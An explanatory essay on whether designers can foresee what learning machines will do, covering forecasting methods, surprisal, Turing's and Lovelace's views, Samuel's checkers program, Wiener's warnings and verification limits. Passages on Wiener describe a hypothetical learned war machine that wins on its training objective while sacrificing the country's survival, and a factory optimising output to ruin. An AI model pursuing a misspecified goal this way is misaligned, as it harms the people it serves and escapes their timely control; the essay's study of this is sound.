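# Can the designers of learning machines anticipate what their systems will do?

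## What does it mean to anticipate a learning machine?

A learning machine is a system that gets its behaviour from training on data or rewards rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include image classifiers, game-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots. The designers of such a system know in detail how they trained it, but they know much less about what the training produced. How far they can foresee what the system will do is partly a technical question and partly a philosophical one, and the answer depends on what counts as foreseeing.

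### Written rules and trained weights

A programmer can write a spam filter as a list of rules, such as discarding any message that contains a certain phrase and keeping anything from a sender in the address book. If the filter discards a wedding invitation, she can find the rule responsible and work out what else would change before she edits it. Much of computer science aims for this. An explainer on emergence in language models by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares such programs to a car, in that someone who knows the parts can more or less account for the whole.

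A designer who trains a neural network chooses an architecture (how many simple computing units there are and how they connect), a body of data, an objective (a measure of how well the network is doing) and an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network to improve on that measure). The optimiser adjusts the *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next, which start out random. The network turns an input into an output, the *loss* measures how far that output falls short, and the optimiser shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This cycle repeats for as long as the designer can afford. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The finished model can output the fact that apples grow on trees, to use CSET's example, although nobody programmed that fact into it.

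The designer can read every trained weight, but there may be billions or trillions of them, and they look about as random as they did before training. Reading them tells her almost nothing about whether the model can add three-digit numbers, so she has to try it. CSET describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

Training often has more than one stage. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as one of polite replies to customers. In *reinforcement learning*, the system's actions receive a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The designer supplies the score but need not know the right action. Once training stops, the weights no longer change. The *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, differ from one input to the next.

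Inputs also come in two kinds. Suppose a designer trains a driving system on daylight footage from California. A sunny afternoon in San Diego is *in-distribution* because it resembles the training data. An icy road at night is *out-of-distribution* because it differs systematically from that data. Low training loss is decent evidence that the system will drive well on the sunny afternoon, but weak evidence that it will handle the icy road.

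### Predicting without explaining, and the reverse

A prediction is a statement of what a system will do, made before anyone has observed the behavior, that can turn out wrong. An explanation accounts for why the system does what it does, in terms of its training or internal workings. People confuse the two because ordinary engineering usually provides both, but it is easy to have one without the other.

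A teacher who has marked a pupil's homework for a year can often predict which sums the pupil will get wrong tomorrow, and even what he will write down, with no idea of how he does the sums in his head. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) puts the human teacher of a learning machine in roughly this position. Someone can also understand a system without being able to predict its output. A competent programmer can explain every line of a short program that computes the digits of pi and prove that it works, but she can only guess the digit at position 10<sup>100</sup>, with a one in ten chance of being right, because nobody has run the program that far.

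*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the anticipation of AI systems as a research field of its own, gives the more ordinary example of a classifier that labels every photograph "cat". The classifier is easy to explain, and its output is easy to predict. But predicting where it will be wrong requires knowing which photographs show cats, and that is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

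The paper ranks prediction above explanation. On this view, if a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than what caused it. The ranking has some merit, because a prediction can be checked against an observable outcome, whereas an explanation can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. A language model that gives reasons for its answer may also only be imitating the way humans give reasons. But without an explanation, we have no warning when conditions change enough to make a predictor fail, as when a teacher who has predicted a pupil's answers well starts predicting them wrongly once the class moves on to fractions.

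### What to predict, and when

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate the "key validity indicators" of AI systems, taken together with their users and tasks. A validity indicator is a measurable outcome that somebody cares about, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, or how much energy it took. The definition deliberately leaves out the system's full behaviour. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants sentences it did not expect, since it would have no use for the model if it could work out every word in advance. But it would still like to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, offend nobody and sell the product.

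Average performance does not settle such questions. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an overall performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can tell which trips to avoid. Another's depends on fog. Predicting the success of two more requires both facts, and for the last two neither fact helps much. A cautious passenger should prefer the systems whose failures he can predict.

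The coarsest thing to predict about a learning machine is its loss, a single number averaged over a huge body of text. A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is somewhat finer. A general tendency, such as how often the system will give dangerous advice, is finer still. The finest thing to predict is one particular output, or at least whether it will be any good.

When a prediction is made matters as much as how detailed it is. Before training, the system does not exist, so the forecaster has to extrapolate from smaller ones. This works well for loss, using fitted formulas called scaling laws, and less reliably for benchmark scores. After training but before release, designers can test the system itself. During use, a person or an automatic filter can make a new prediction for each request, either before the system runs or after it produces an output but before anyone acts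 on it.

A model may behave well in a small trial before release and then do something dangerous somewhere in the billions of requests that follow. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each test query, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even when all these probabilities are tiny, some are larger than others, and the largest in the sample grows in a regular way with the number of queries. By extending that trend, they could forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested, for example from a thousand to a million. This method forecasts a tendency, since it estimates how likely the worst queries are to produce the behaviour without identifying those queries.

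A forecaster who knows only a system's average score cannot tell which questions it is more likely to answer correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, averages 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, so the forecaster must give it a 79.8% chance on both the easiest problem and the hardest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales of demand, including logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and on another scale for how hard the answer is to guess. For each system they studied, they then trained a simple statistical model to predict from these ratings which questions the system would answer correctly.

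The forecasts were scored by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the system got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does predicting the system's average success rate for every question. Across 15 language models, forecasts based on the demand ratings had a weighted average score of 0.84 on questions like those in the forecaster's training data, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to forecast from the raw text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar questions, but 0.69 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

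The forecaster is also a learning machine, with its own out-of-distribution problem. The drop was worst for the reasoning models, with the figure for OpenAI's o1 falling from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their question set, including a shortage of very hard items. That is plausible, but to confirm it someone would have to fill the gaps and show that the figure recovers. Much stronger systems have appeared since, and for them the shortage of hard items must be even worse.

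Even a rough forecast for each request can be worth making. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which researchers used four versions of GPT-3 to tidy up data and refused every request with a forecast chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures but also lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

The forecaster can also look inside the system. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations before it starts to answer and estimate how it will behave. The probes are calibrated to give an estimate only when their confidence is high. They fail when the outcome depends on facts outside the model. An important example is whether the model will answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

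### Surprise, measured in bits

Whether an event is surprising depends on who was doing the forecasting. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, collected 18 mathematical definitions of surprise from research on the brain and behaviour, and every one of them takes the observer's beliefs as an input. The most useful one here is *surprisal*. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to the thing that then happened,

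surprisal = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*

and the unit is the bit. An event to which she gave 50% carries 1 bit. One to which she gave 1% carries log<sub>2</sub> 100, about 6.6 bits. A certainty carries none, and something she had declared impossible carries infinitely many. For independent events the surprisals add, so two separate 1% events come to about 13.3 bits.

A language model's loss is the average of this same quantity, with the model as the forecaster and the text as the event. Low loss means that the text has low surprisal for the model. It does not show how well the designer can forecast the model, so a model with very low loss may still surprise the people who trained it.

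With surprisal in hand, unpredictability becomes a quantity as well. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* starts from a family *F* of forecasters that share a limited budget of data, memory and computing power, and sets a system's unpredictability *Q* equal to the average penalty of the best forecaster in the family:

*Q* = min<sub>*f* in *F*</sub> E[ *S*(*f*, *v*) ]

Here *v* is the outcome that occurs and *S* is a penalty, such as surprisal, that is lowest on average for a forecaster who states the true probabilities. On this definition, a system is unpredictable only relative to forecasters with given means. Adding forecasters to the family can lower *Q* but never raise it, and *Q* need not fall to zero. For a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is a 70% chance of heads, and its surprisal still averages 0.88 bits per toss. Chatbots commonly choose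 their words partly at random, so some of their unpredictability is irreducible in the same way.

*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that surprisal conflates how improbable an event was with how much anyone learns from it. This weakness matters for learning machines. A paragraph of chatbot prose can carry hundreds of bits of surprisal because so many other wordings would have worked, yet leave the reader's view of the chatbot unchanged, whereas one short reply that reveals a password may overturn that view. Modirshanechi and colleagues make a similar distinction using the weather. Someone who expects sunshine and sees fresh snow may be surprised because her expectation failed, or because she now has to trust the forecast less.

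When a designer reports that her system surprised her, it helps to know what she was missing, which may have been only the calculation. Each new digit from the pi program gives the programmer 3.3 bits of information, because he has all the facts and the correct theory but has not run the program. A designer who has the weights and the input but has not run the network is in the same position. People also leave much simpler calculations undone. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reviews research which found that human ratings of difficulty are a good guide to where language models fail, but that people make poor use of difficulty when they try to spot the errors.

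Or the designer may have lacked information. A model that answers an obscure question perfectly looks brilliant until someone finds the question and its answer in the training data. Zhou and colleagues rate every question for "atypicality" because a model may answer a familiar question from memory. The designer's reasoning could have been sound, and searching the training data would have prevented her surprise.

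A wrong theory does more damage, because a designer who keeps using it will make bad forecasts however many facts and however much computing power she has. Zhou and colleagues point to language models that solved very hard college-level problems but struggled with basic sums. A designer would misjudge such models if she assumed, as is reasonable with human students, that anyone who can do university mathematics can also do arithmetic. Suppose she relies on that assumption and gives a 1% chance of failure on any easy question, while the system fails one easy question in five (the figures are invented). Her log loss is 6.6 bits on each failure and averages 1.34 bits over all the questions. A colleague with no theory, who has counted past failures and predicts a 20% chance of failure every time, averages 0.72 bits. The theory accounts for the gap of 0.62 bits, which will remain however many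 questions the designer sees unless she gives the theory up. To get below 0.72 bits, the colleague needs to know something about the individual questions, which ratings of their demands can provide.

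## Did the first designers of learning machines expect to be surprised?

Most of the first designers expected to be surprised, though they disagreed about what a surprise proved. The argument began a century before anyone had a working electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In Note G, which explains how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

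### What Lovelace claimed

Lovelace's second remark says that the engine can do any task a programmer knows how to order. People often remember it as saying that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, but the British mathematician Alan Turing noted in 1950 that her sentence does not contain the word "only". Adding that word means that a programmer must have known how to order anything the engine does, which comes close to ruling out surprises by definition. However, her first remark, that the engine originates nothing, is close to the popular version, so the missing word does not entirely clear her of that view.

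Douglas Hartree, a physicist who worked with early computers, quoted Lovelace in 1949 and took her to be describing the machines of her own day. He thought her remarks did not rule out ever building equipment that would "think for itself", or equipment with something like a conditioned reflex that could serve as a basis for learning. Whether this was possible in principle was, he thought, an exciting question.

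Turing agreed with Hartree and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with enough storage, enough speed and the right program it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can learn, Babbage's engine could have learned too, although Lovelace had no evidence of it. Enough storage and speed would be hard to get from a machine made of wheels and cards. But the argument moves the dispute from the hardware to the program, because if machines cannot originate anything, the reason has to lie in what programs can do.

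### Turing's surprises

Turing next looks for a version of the objection that he can answer directly. He finds it hard to settle the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, because nobody can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher. He prefers the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and replies that machines surprise him all the time, usually because he has not done enough calculation to know what to expect, or has done it in a hurry. He assumes that the voltage in one place is the same as in another, forgets the assumption, and is surprised when the experiment comes out differently.

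Turing expects critics to reply that his surprise at what a machine does comes from a creative act in his own mind, and that the machine deserves no credit. He answers that finding anything surprising takes the same mental act, whether the cause is a machine, a book or another person, so the objection cannot count against machines in particular.

He then describes the mistake he thinks lies behind the objection. Philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Anyone who believes this will think that a programmer already knows a program's results, and will see no value in working them out. The assumption is useful in many situations, but it is false. The rules of checkers fit on a page and determine the result of perfect play, but nobody knew until 2007 that the result is a draw.

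The appeal to surprise is weaker as a reply to Lovelace. Turing was surprised when he misjudged a voltage, but nobody would say that the circuit had originated anything. His ignorance was of the mildest kind, since he just hadn't bothered to do a calculation. A programmer waiting for the next digit of pi is ignorant in the same way. Something can also be original without surprising anyone that it is. A publisher who commissions a tenth novel from an inventive writer can be fairly sure of getting something original. Someone who believes that machines originate nothing could therefore accept that everything on Turing's list was surprising and still hold that belief.

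Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, develops this complaint in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021). In her view, Turing lost the point of Lovelace's remark when he replaced originality with surprise. To originate something, a person has to understand other people's shared expectations and challenge them while remaining intelligible. A pupil who has mastered long division can work alone without necessarily being able to question the rules he was taught. Delacroix argues that today's learning machines lack this ability to question rules. She allows that some machines produce deeper surprises than Turing's, since a surprising move in a game can make experts rethink the game, whereas Turing's surprise about a voltage only corrected his calculation.

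Her standard is demanding, since most people would call a new proof of an old theorem original even if it challenged no shared expectation. For designers, though, whether an output is original matters less than whether they could have foreseen it, because a derivative output they failed to foresee can do as much damage as an original one.

Turing gave a better answer to Lovelace in another part of the paper. Right after discussing Hartree, he promises to return to the question under the heading of learning machines, where he mentions Lovelace twice more. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that Turing's discussion of learning machines belongs with his reply to Lovelace rather than with his reply to what he calls the mathematical objection, which uses Gödel's theorem and related results to show that any given machine must fail on some questions. Turing answers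 the mathematical objection without appealing to learning. He points out that nobody has proved humans free of similar limits, and that one machine may be able to answer a question that another can't.

The text supports Abramson. If a machine acquires its working rules through teaching, its programmer did not write those rules and may not know them. The machine is then no longer limited to what she knows how to order it to do. This reply holds even if no one has calculated carelessly.

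### The ignorant teacher

Turing opens his discussion of learning machines with Lovelace's view, on which a person injects an idea into a machine and the machine responds for a while and then stops, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He compares this with an atomic pile below its critical size, where the disturbance from each incoming neutron dies away, whereas in a larger pile it keeps growing. He suggests that most human minds are "subcritical", since an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and he asks whether a machine could be supercritical, which Lovelace had denied.

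Turing gives no formula, but the comparison implies one. If each idea leads on average to *r* further ideas, and *r* is below 1, then one injected idea produces in total

1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

ideas, counting itself. That comes to 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. A designer who put *r* at 0.9 when it was really 0.99 would expect a tenth of what she got, so on this picture the most fertile machines would also be the hardest to forecast. Turing did not claim to have proved anything here. He called the passage a recitation "tending to produce belief".

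Turing wanted to teach a machine because programming it entirely by hand would take too long. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He guessed that a computer would need about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in it. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that speed sixty programmers would need fifty years, even if they never had to discard any work. It seemed quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind, educate it, and try a different child program if the first one learned badly.

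Turing proposed teaching a machine partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat whatever it did just before, and a reward signal makes it more likely. Turing taught one such machine a few things this way, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the machine receives at most one bit of information from each reward or punishment. A thousand signals therefore carry at most 1,000 bits, while the Manchester computer that Turing used could store about 165,000. If a machine of that size filled its store while learning from a thousand signals, nearly all of the contents would have to come from somewhere other than the rewards and punishments. Turing suggested that the teacher also give orders in a symbolic language, which would reduce the number of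 rewards and punishments required.

Some of the contents would come from chance, because Turing thought it wise to give a learning machine a random element. He describes learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. His small example of a search is to look for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, either by counting up from 51 or by drawing numbers at random. Counting is faster here, because the only such number is 81, which takes 31 tries to reach by counting and about 150 on average by drawing at random. Turing argues that random search works well when many solutions exist, as he expects in learning. That is reasonable, but it has a drawback he does not mention. If many forms of behaviour would satisfy the teacher and the machine settles on one of them partly by chance, the teacher cannot predict which one he will get.

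In his best-known remark about prediction, Turing writes that the teacher of a learning machine is often "very largely ignorant" of its inner workings, yet can "to some extent" predict what it will do. He expects both to hold most strongly late in the education of a machine whose original design is well tried. He does not say why. A plausible reason is that a teacher who has already taught several machines of the same design can draw on that experience, while every lesson takes the contents of the machine further from anything that he or the programmer wrote. Turing could not say how much a teacher would be able to predict, since nobody had a machine on which to measure it.

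Turing contrasts this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment and manages it only with a struggle. He does not regard the teacher's ignorance as a defect. At the start of the paper, he says that his definition of a machine should allow for one that works even though its engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used a largely experimental method.

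Turing also did not think that unpredictability was by itself a sign of intelligence. He pointed out that most possible programs would make a computer do things that look senseless or random. He presumed that intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the complete discipline of computation, without becoming random or getting stuck in pointless loops. This is a sensible warning against being too impressed by surprises, but it gives designers little guidance. A program with a small bug also departs slightly from discipline, and Turing offered no way to tell the two apart in advance.

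Turing expected learning machines to make mistakes. He distinguished errors of functioning, where a fault makes the machine behave differently from its design, from errors of conclusion, where the machine works perfectly but produces a false statement. A machine that generalises from experience must be expected to make errors of conclusion occasionally. So a designer can foresee that errors will happen without foreseeing which ones.

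Turing also addresses a puzzle about how a machine can learn. If its rules describe how it will react whatever its history, learning should not be able to change them. Turing answers that those rules stay fixed, and that learning changes lesser rules, which are valid only temporarily. He draws a parallel with the United States Constitution. A lawyer may know the Constitution by heart and still have to look up what the legislature passed last week. Similarly, the designer of a learning machine wrote the fixed rules that govern learning but has to inspect the machine to find out what it has learned.

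Turing had these ideas before 1950. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he imagined a machine that altered its own instructions through experience until it resembled a pupil who had learned much from his master and added much more by his own work. He thought people would then have to regard the machine as intelligent. In *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, he argued that this judgement depends partly on the person judging, because we feel little temptation to call something intelligent when we can explain and predict what it does. A machine might therefore seem intelligent to a visitor but not to its designer.

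This is a shrewd observation about people, and it fits the way surprisal depends on the forecaster, but it would make a poor definition of intelligence. A designer could remove her machine's intelligence just by studying it for long enough, and a chess champion would become less intelligent whenever a rival worked out his openings. The claim that intelligent machines surprise us would also be true by definition, and so useless as a forecast. The imitation game partly avoids the problem, because the judge sees only typed answers and cannot study the mechanism.

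### Can a machine outplay its designer?

Games provided a measurable test in the dispute about originality, because a program that beats its programmer has produced something the programmer could not have supplied by playing in its place. The possibility was already in the popular press when Turing wrote. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) allowed that a chess machine might well defeat its programmer, and added that a programmer who was annoyed enough could easily weaken its play. The article's author evidently distinguished losing to a machine from losing control of it.

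W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), asked the question in the title of a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* He separated generating possibilities from selecting among them to answer the natural doubt that a machine gets everything from its designer and so can hardly have more skill than he does. Generating moves or strategies takes no skill, and a source of random noise can do it. Selecting among them does take skill, but a designer can build a machine that selects by results. He needs a test for this, such as whether the game was won, but does not need to know which strategies will pass it.

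Suppose, for illustration, that one random change in a hundred improves the way a machine plays. If the machine tries a thousand changes and keeps those that help, it ends up with about ten improvements, none of which its designer thought of. Finding them takes a thousand trials, each of which may require many games. The results can also mislead. Luck has a large effect on games between evenly matched players, so the machine will keep some changes that only seemed to help. It will also keep some that help only against the opponents it played.

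The argument establishes that a machine can outplay its designer. It also implies that the designer couldn't have listed the good changes beforehand, because he would then have put them in himself. He can forecast that the machine will improve at whatever the test measures, but he has to wait to see how it will play.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a machine of roughly this type for checkers. His program looked several moves ahead and assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. It could rarely see as far as the end of the game, so it had to judge the positions where it stopped looking. It did so with a weighted sum,

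score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub>

where each *x* measures a feature of the position, such as who has more pieces or how freely they can move, and each *w* sets how much that feature counts and whether it is good or bad.

The program learned in two ways. The first was rote learning, in which it stored positions along with the scores it had computed for them. When a stored position came up at the end of a later search, its score already reflected several moves of looking ahead, so the search effectively reached further than before. The second was adjusting the weights. The program compared the score it gave a position before looking ahead with the score it computed afterwards, and shifted the weights to bring the first closer to the second, on the assumption that looking ahead made the score more reliable. It practised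 against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed.

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reports that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He gave it the rules, a "sense of direction" and a redundant, incomplete list of features that he thought had something to do with the game. The sense of direction was essential because, without some fixed idea of what counts as progress, the weights on the features could all shrink to zero. Every position would then score the same, and the two scores being compared would agree perfectly while the program learned nothing about checkers. Samuel left the signs and sizes of the weights for the program to determine because he did not know them.

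A program can beat its author without playing well. In the sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported much stronger play but conceded that the program still could not outplay checker masters. Beating its author also does not prove that the program had learned anything he did not know. A machine that cannot learn could beat its programmer by searching more positions than he can, and his surprise would again be the kind Turing described, caused by not having done the calculation himself.

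Learning made Samuel's checkers program even harder to predict. Given the final weights and a lot of patience, he could have worked out its next move on paper. Before training, he would also have had to work through hours of practice games to get the weights, so it was far easier to run the machine.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, soon used Samuel's program as evidence in an argument that Samuel did not like. Many people believed that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, and concluded that a machine must always remain subject to its makers. This belief worried Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) answered that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and may be both effective and dangerous as a result.

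Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, learning programs for checkers played markedly better than the people who had programmed them (Samuel himself gave a slightly lower number of hours). The programs were limited to a fixed set of features they could use, but their tactics could be quite unforeseen, and Wiener saw originality even in how they weighted their strategy. He concluded that they had escaped from the "completely effective control" of the man who made them.

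Wiener's own description of these programs, however, includes a predictable weakness. They were clumsy in the endgame because most of them used one strategy throughout. That suits checkers until few pieces remain and the player has to manoeuvre them into position. Anyone who knew the game and the design of such a program could have predicted this weakness before training, without knowing any of the weights, because practice could not give the program a separate endgame policy that its design had no place for. Knowing the fixed rules therefore does allow some predictions, especially about what a machine will not learn.

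The article's main argument, however, is about time. Wiener concedes that we may be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we build "sooner or later". But machines act faster than people, and understanding that comes after a machine has finished its task cannot prevent the harm. He compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but lack the information he needs to know when to use it.

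The argument in effect compares how long people need to understand what a machine is doing with how long the machine needs to do something irreversible. A faster machine can do something irreversible sooner, and a machine that learns takes longer to understand, because its designer has to find out what it has learned before she can work out where that will lead. There is much danger only when understanding is slow and irreversible action is quick. A checkers program can be fast and opaque without much danger, because its owner can stop after any game and look at the weights.

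Wiener illustrates the point with a bottle factory that maximises output until its owner goes bankrupt, having learned six months late that he should have stopped. The example is weak, because the owner had plenty of time to check the warehouse and never did. Wiener's machine that learns when to push the button in a nuclear war is a better example, because nobody can safely test it on the real task or undo the result. Its designers have to train it on war games, since enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival.

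Wiener concludes that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Designers must therefore be sure before the machine runs, when they know least about how it will behave. He offers no method for becoming sure. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do, so he seems to have thought that harder thinking would help.

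Samuel published his reply in *Science* in September 1960. In passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is no genie, has no will, and produces only what has been put into it, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he writes, are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. He argues that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

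Samuel's claim is convincing as an account of where the machine's goals come from. The checkers program tried to win because he had set it up to win, and every weight it found came from a procedure he wrote. But he also wanted the claim to answer Wiener's warning, and for that it would have to cover foresight. The phrase about subsidiary intentions shows the difficulty. A consequence can follow strictly from rules a person wrote without that person having any idea of it, as Turing had pointed out ten years earlier. By his own account, Samuel did not know the correct signs and weights for his list of features, and he gave the program a method for finding them.

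His exception for malfunctions is also too narrow. It covers what Turing called errors of functioning but not errors of conclusion, even though a learning program can end up with a bad weight while every component works. The choice between magic and a mechanical mind would not have troubled Turing, who was open to the idea that the mind is mechanical. He suggested that if we strip away the mind's mechanical functions like the skins of an onion, we may find nothing left at the centre.

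Turing's distinction between the fixed rules and the rules that learning changes resolves much of the disagreement. Samuel was right that the programmer specifies the fixed rules, and Wiener was right that the programmer may not know the ones that learning changes. An essay in Creative Computing (1977) accepts both points. It grants that if a computer thinks, learns and creates, it does so by virtue of its program, but argues that this does not mean the programmer can predict its behaviour accurately.

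Samuel's remaining disagreement with Wiener was about danger, and he did not soften his position. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that the technology was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted in 1981 on an earlier paper by Wiener, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused those who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred Wiener's 1952 description of the machine's dangers as those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

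That older view is less reassuring than Samuel thought. A programmer who builds a mistake into a machine usually does not know it, or he would have fixed it. The machine then does what he specified, and the result surprises him even though he is to blame for it. Wiener's war machine fails in this way, without malfunctioning or having a will of its own.

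## Are there limits in principle to predicting a learned system?

Turing and Wiener traced surprise to hurried calculation, the slowness of human thought, and ignorance of what a machine had learned. Better tools could help with all three. But there are also several arguments from logic, cryptography, the study of very simple programs, and chess that some unpredictability would remain whatever tools people had.

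### Undecidability and cost

Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as printing the word "launch" at some point. This holds for any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on what a program does and not on how its code is written.

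No checker can always determine whether a program will print "launch". If someone had such a checker, she could take any program *P* and write a new program that runs *P* silently and prints "launch" if *P* finishes. By running the checker on the new program, she could find out whether *P* finishes. But no method can determine that for every program, a result that goes back to Turing's work of 1936.

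The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it does not make any particular program unpredictable. People often prove things about programs they have not run. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "launch". Running a program, meanwhile, may not show what it will eventually do, since one that has not printed "launch" after a year may still print it tomorrow. Two researchers quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) are therefore slightly wrong to conclude, from work by Turing and Alonzo Church, that nobody can be sure a piece of code will always behave as desired without running it.

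The theorem also depends on programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. A trained network with fixed weights turns an input into an output in a fixed number of steps. If its inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and in principle someone could list them all with their outputs.

Turing had noticed this about digital computers in general. In the physical world, he wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Computers move between clearly separate states, so small errors do not grow like this, and a table of the states is enough to predict everything the machine will do. But the table would be huge, since the Manchester computer had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> possible states. A chatbot that accepts a thousand word-pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible inputs.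 If it can also keep notes and act on its own output in a loop, it is more like the programs in Rice's theorem, but its memory is still finite and its designer can stop it after a set number of steps.

So for a real network the obstacle is cost, and the cost of a table is hopeless. A designer might still hope to prove something about all the inputs at once without listing them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how hard this can be, even for simple properties of a common type of network. Its units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

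ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

Suppose a designer specifies a range of inputs and a range of bad outputs, using simple linear limits, and asks whether any input in the first range leads to an output in the second. Katz and colleagues argue that this problem is NP-complete. The designer can quickly check a suspected bad input by running the network, but a fast method that always finds a bad input, or shows that none exists, would also solve a large family of other problems with no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

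The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is true, or *c* is false", and the task is to find out whether any choice of true and false satisfies the whole list. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "*c* is false" with 1 − *c*. If the three alternatives in a condition have values *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and *q*<sub>3</sub>, a single ReLU can compute

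*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub>))

which is 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up the *y* values for all *n* conditions. Its output can reach *n* only if some input satisfies every condition, so anyone who could always answer the question about the network could also solve the puzzle.

This assumes that every input is exactly 0 or 1, whereas a real network's inputs can lie in between. Katz and colleagues add a piece of network meant to exclude those values, but as printed it doesn't work, because it allows an input of 0.5. An easy repair is to require that *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) equal zero. This leaves 0 and 1 as the only possible inputs in that range, so the theorem still holds.

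NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, and a simple method may have to examine them all. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the main idea of Reluplex, the method Katz and colleagues devised, as delaying the splitting into cases for as long as possible. Reluplex starts with a trial solution that may break some of the ReLU rules, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits on a unit only when repeated repairs fail. Often the limits it has already worked out show that a unit must be on or must be off, so it never has to check the alternative.

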